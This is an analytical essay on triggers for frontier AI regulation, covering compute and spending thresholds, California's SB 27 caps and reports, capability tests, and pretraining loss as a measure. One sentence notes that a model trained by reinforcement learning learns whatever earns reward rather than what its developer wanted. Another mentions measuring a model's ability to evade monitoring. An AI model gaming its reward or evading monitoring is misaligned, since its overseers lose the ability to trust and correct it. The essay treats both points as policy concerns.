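Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for entity-based triggers, which depend on characteristics of the developer, such as its research spending, rather than on a single model. A company can find a cheaper way to train a model and still spend billions on AI research. It also can't cut that spending much without falling behind its competitors, but it may lose very little by training one model with slightly less compute.

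An entity-based trigger can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model, especially by copying methods that larger companies paid to discover. The experts who advised Governor Newsom in 2025 made a similar point about company size in general. This kind of trigger is therefore better suited to a law on the conduct of leading laboratories than to one meant to find every model with a certain ability.

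California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines the two approaches. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on the same day as AB 1, with the same sponsors. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill applies to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The spending includes compute and staff pay.

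From April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of its computing power that such a developer can use for frontier research. It would also impose a waiting period after each change to a model's weights, during which the developer could sell access to the model but not use it to automate its own research. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank. Later in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services would gain power to slow development in other ways.

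These consequences are much heavier than a duty to report, and Heim and Koessler had argued that compute is too crude a measure to justify heavy consequences. The $1 billion condition helps by limiting the bill to a few very rich companies, but compute still determines which of their models the rules cover. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, name this as one of their two main concerns. The other is that the bill may slow development too little and too late.

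Models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt from the waiting period. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that threshold could probably already outperform the older, larger models that a company could use after waiting several months. The company could therefore use the smaller model for its research and lose little. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

Compute also affects the spending condition, because the $1 billion has to be spent on models above 10^25. A company that spent $5 billion on research, but only $900 million of it on such models, would escape the cap despite spending five times the amount in the definition. A covered developer could also let a startup do research with its models and benefit from the results, since the startup's work would not count towards the developer's cap.

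Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but expects "very good objections" to its main provisions. He also mentions one OpenAI employee who likes AB 1 but worries about capping compute by percentage.

### Reports on how companies divide their compute

According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), SB 27 would also require a new monthly report on how a developer divides its computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Lifland and colleagues say the reports would also cover the abilities of the developer's models and include surveys of how much AI speeds up its employees' work.

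Unlike a model's training total, these figures would show whether a company's safety work keeps pace with its other research. They would also include experiments, which the training total leaves out.

Anthropic has already tried this voluntarily. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates compute. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

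One week of data is weak evidence, because a single large training run could change the percentages. The company also decided what counted as safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer but also easier to sell, so another developer could classify the same work differently. Monthly reports would deal with the first problem, and a common definition of safety work would help with the second.

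Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how auditors could check such figures. A company would log every job run on its chips, with the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities research, which makes models more capable, and everything else, and publish the totals. In their illustration, capabilities research normally takes 66% of a company's compute, but 20% under a policy to slow development.

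They think the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. That would be enough to distinguish 66% from 20%, but it might be useless for checking Anthropic's safety share, which was only about 6% of research compute.

SB 27 would be easier to cheat than a rule that counts chip-hours, because it counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses half of its identical chips for research and half for customers. If the research chips work with 16-bit numbers and the others with 8-bit numbers, the others perform about twice as many operations. Research then takes 50% of the chip-hours but only about 33% of the operations, so the company could comply with a 40% cap on research without changing how it uses its chips.

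Independent verification of the reports would start in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Until then, outsiders could compare the reports with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research and for running their models. The comparison might expose a badly wrong total, but it would not show how much of a company's research was about safety.

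The greenhouse gas evidence suggests that publishing such figures could change behaviour, since factories cut emissions once they could compare themselves with competitors. But comparisons could either raise or lower spending on safety. A developer that devoted 10% of its research compute to safety might decide this was too much if it learned that a rival devoted 6%. Under SB 27, the state could limit such cuts by setting a minimum share for reducing risks.

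### Testing what models can do

A law could also apply to any model that tests show to have dangerous abilities, however little compute its developer used. The voluntary federal framework of June 2026 takes this approach to hacking abilities. According to Newsweek, Microsoft has proposed going further, with legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and government evaluation of advanced models.

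Such a trigger would deal directly with algorithmic progress, but somebody must still decide which models to test. Testing every model a developer trains would waste much of the effort on harmless ones, but a developer allowed to choose might leave out the models most likely to meet the trigger. A compute threshold set well below the frontier could determine which models to test.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while pretraining loss has held up remarkably well as a measure. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a test no longer distinguishes the most dangerous models from the rest. A fixed test can still work if the law is concerned with a fixed danger, such as models that can help someone make a particular weapon, because it then doesn't matter that many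 models pass.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a basis for shared limits on AI development. Developers would agree not to train models past a certain level until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The agreement would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same measure to trigger reporting requirements.

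Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Each time the model predicts the next token, it assigns a probability p to the token that actually follows. The loss is the average of

−ln(p)

over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. Perplexity, the term Pachocki uses, is e raised to the power of the loss, so the first model has a perplexity of 2.

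A loss threshold appeals to regulators because loss measures the result of pre-training rather than the compute used. If a better method lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a loss threshold still covers a model that a compute threshold would miss. Developers can also predict a model's loss from smaller runs, so they could notify the regulator before training finished, which they can't do with most tests of ability.

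*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on code from the company's own systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a fall that used to take three and a half years takes six months, so developers could reach any limit much sooner than the earlier trend suggests.

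*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, called the measure a natural one to set limits around. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also backed common limits.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December in the same article that disclosed Anthropic's compute use. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the article, describes them.

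Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's models differ even more:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
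| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A lower loss is better, so a trigger at a loss of 0.89 would have covered only GPT-4.5 and missed o1 and o3, which were both more capable. A compute threshold at least counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, though it doesn't measure how much they improve the model.

The same weakness appears over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator who watched only loss would have concluded that very little was happening.

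Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, which makes its loss infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but subtler ones would be harder to judge because a developer might have a good engineering reason to change how it splits text into tokens.

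Comparing companies is difficult even if nobody cheats. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so oaoage reports that only the slopes of their curves are comparable, not the levels. A trigger would need one test set for everyone, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build fairly easily.

The third objection applies more to a limit than to a reporting trigger. If companies could not lower their loss any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A model trained this way learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its developer wanted. According to Lorica, Anthropic also pointed out that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better training methods and then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted.

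A duty to report at a certain loss would create much less pressure of this kind, because a company that crossed it would have to file documents rather than stop. The incentive to avoid a threshold depends on what a company must do once it crosses it, as with company size in securities law.

Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues would welcome a limit on loss as one part of a larger system. oaoage reports that Anthropic also wants several measures, covering a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on them with OpenAI and others. Using several measures would make it harder to miss a dangerous model if crossing any one of them were enough to trigger the rules. SB 53 and SB 27 each require a developer to meet two conditions, which makes a dangerous model easier to miss.

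*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (early 2025) argues that regulation becomes more diffuse and complex once capabilities go beyond what larger pre-training runs alone can produce. It proposes more transparency, along with oversight at new technical bottlenecks in AI development.

### California's plans and a possible federal override

On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom published recommendations, written by state officials and outside experts, for strengthening California's law. They include safety standards that "all AI companies must follow", independent testing during training, development and deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

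Standards for literally all AI companies would need no compute threshold. AB 1 covers only developers of models above 10^25 operations. That limit is probably sensible for its most expensive requirements, since the state could not put evaluators inside every company that trains a model. Simpler duties, such as reporting a serious incident, could apply much more widely at little cost, because a company with no incidents would have nothing to file.

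The recommendations have no legal force, and AB 1 and SB 27 have only been introduced. The legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsom's last term ends that month, so a new governor would decide whether to sign the bills. Lifland and colleagues note that SB 27's starting date of 1 April would be very fast for a legislature.

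Congress could override both bills. The bipartisan Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and, for three years after taking effect, block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that it could conflict with California's plans for testing and controlling AI development. The act is a discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced, and the next Congress begins on 3 January.

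If Congress wrote a compute figure into such a law, better training methods could make it obsolete well before the three years ended and the states could act again. Letting an agency change the figure, as the European Commission can, would reduce that risk.
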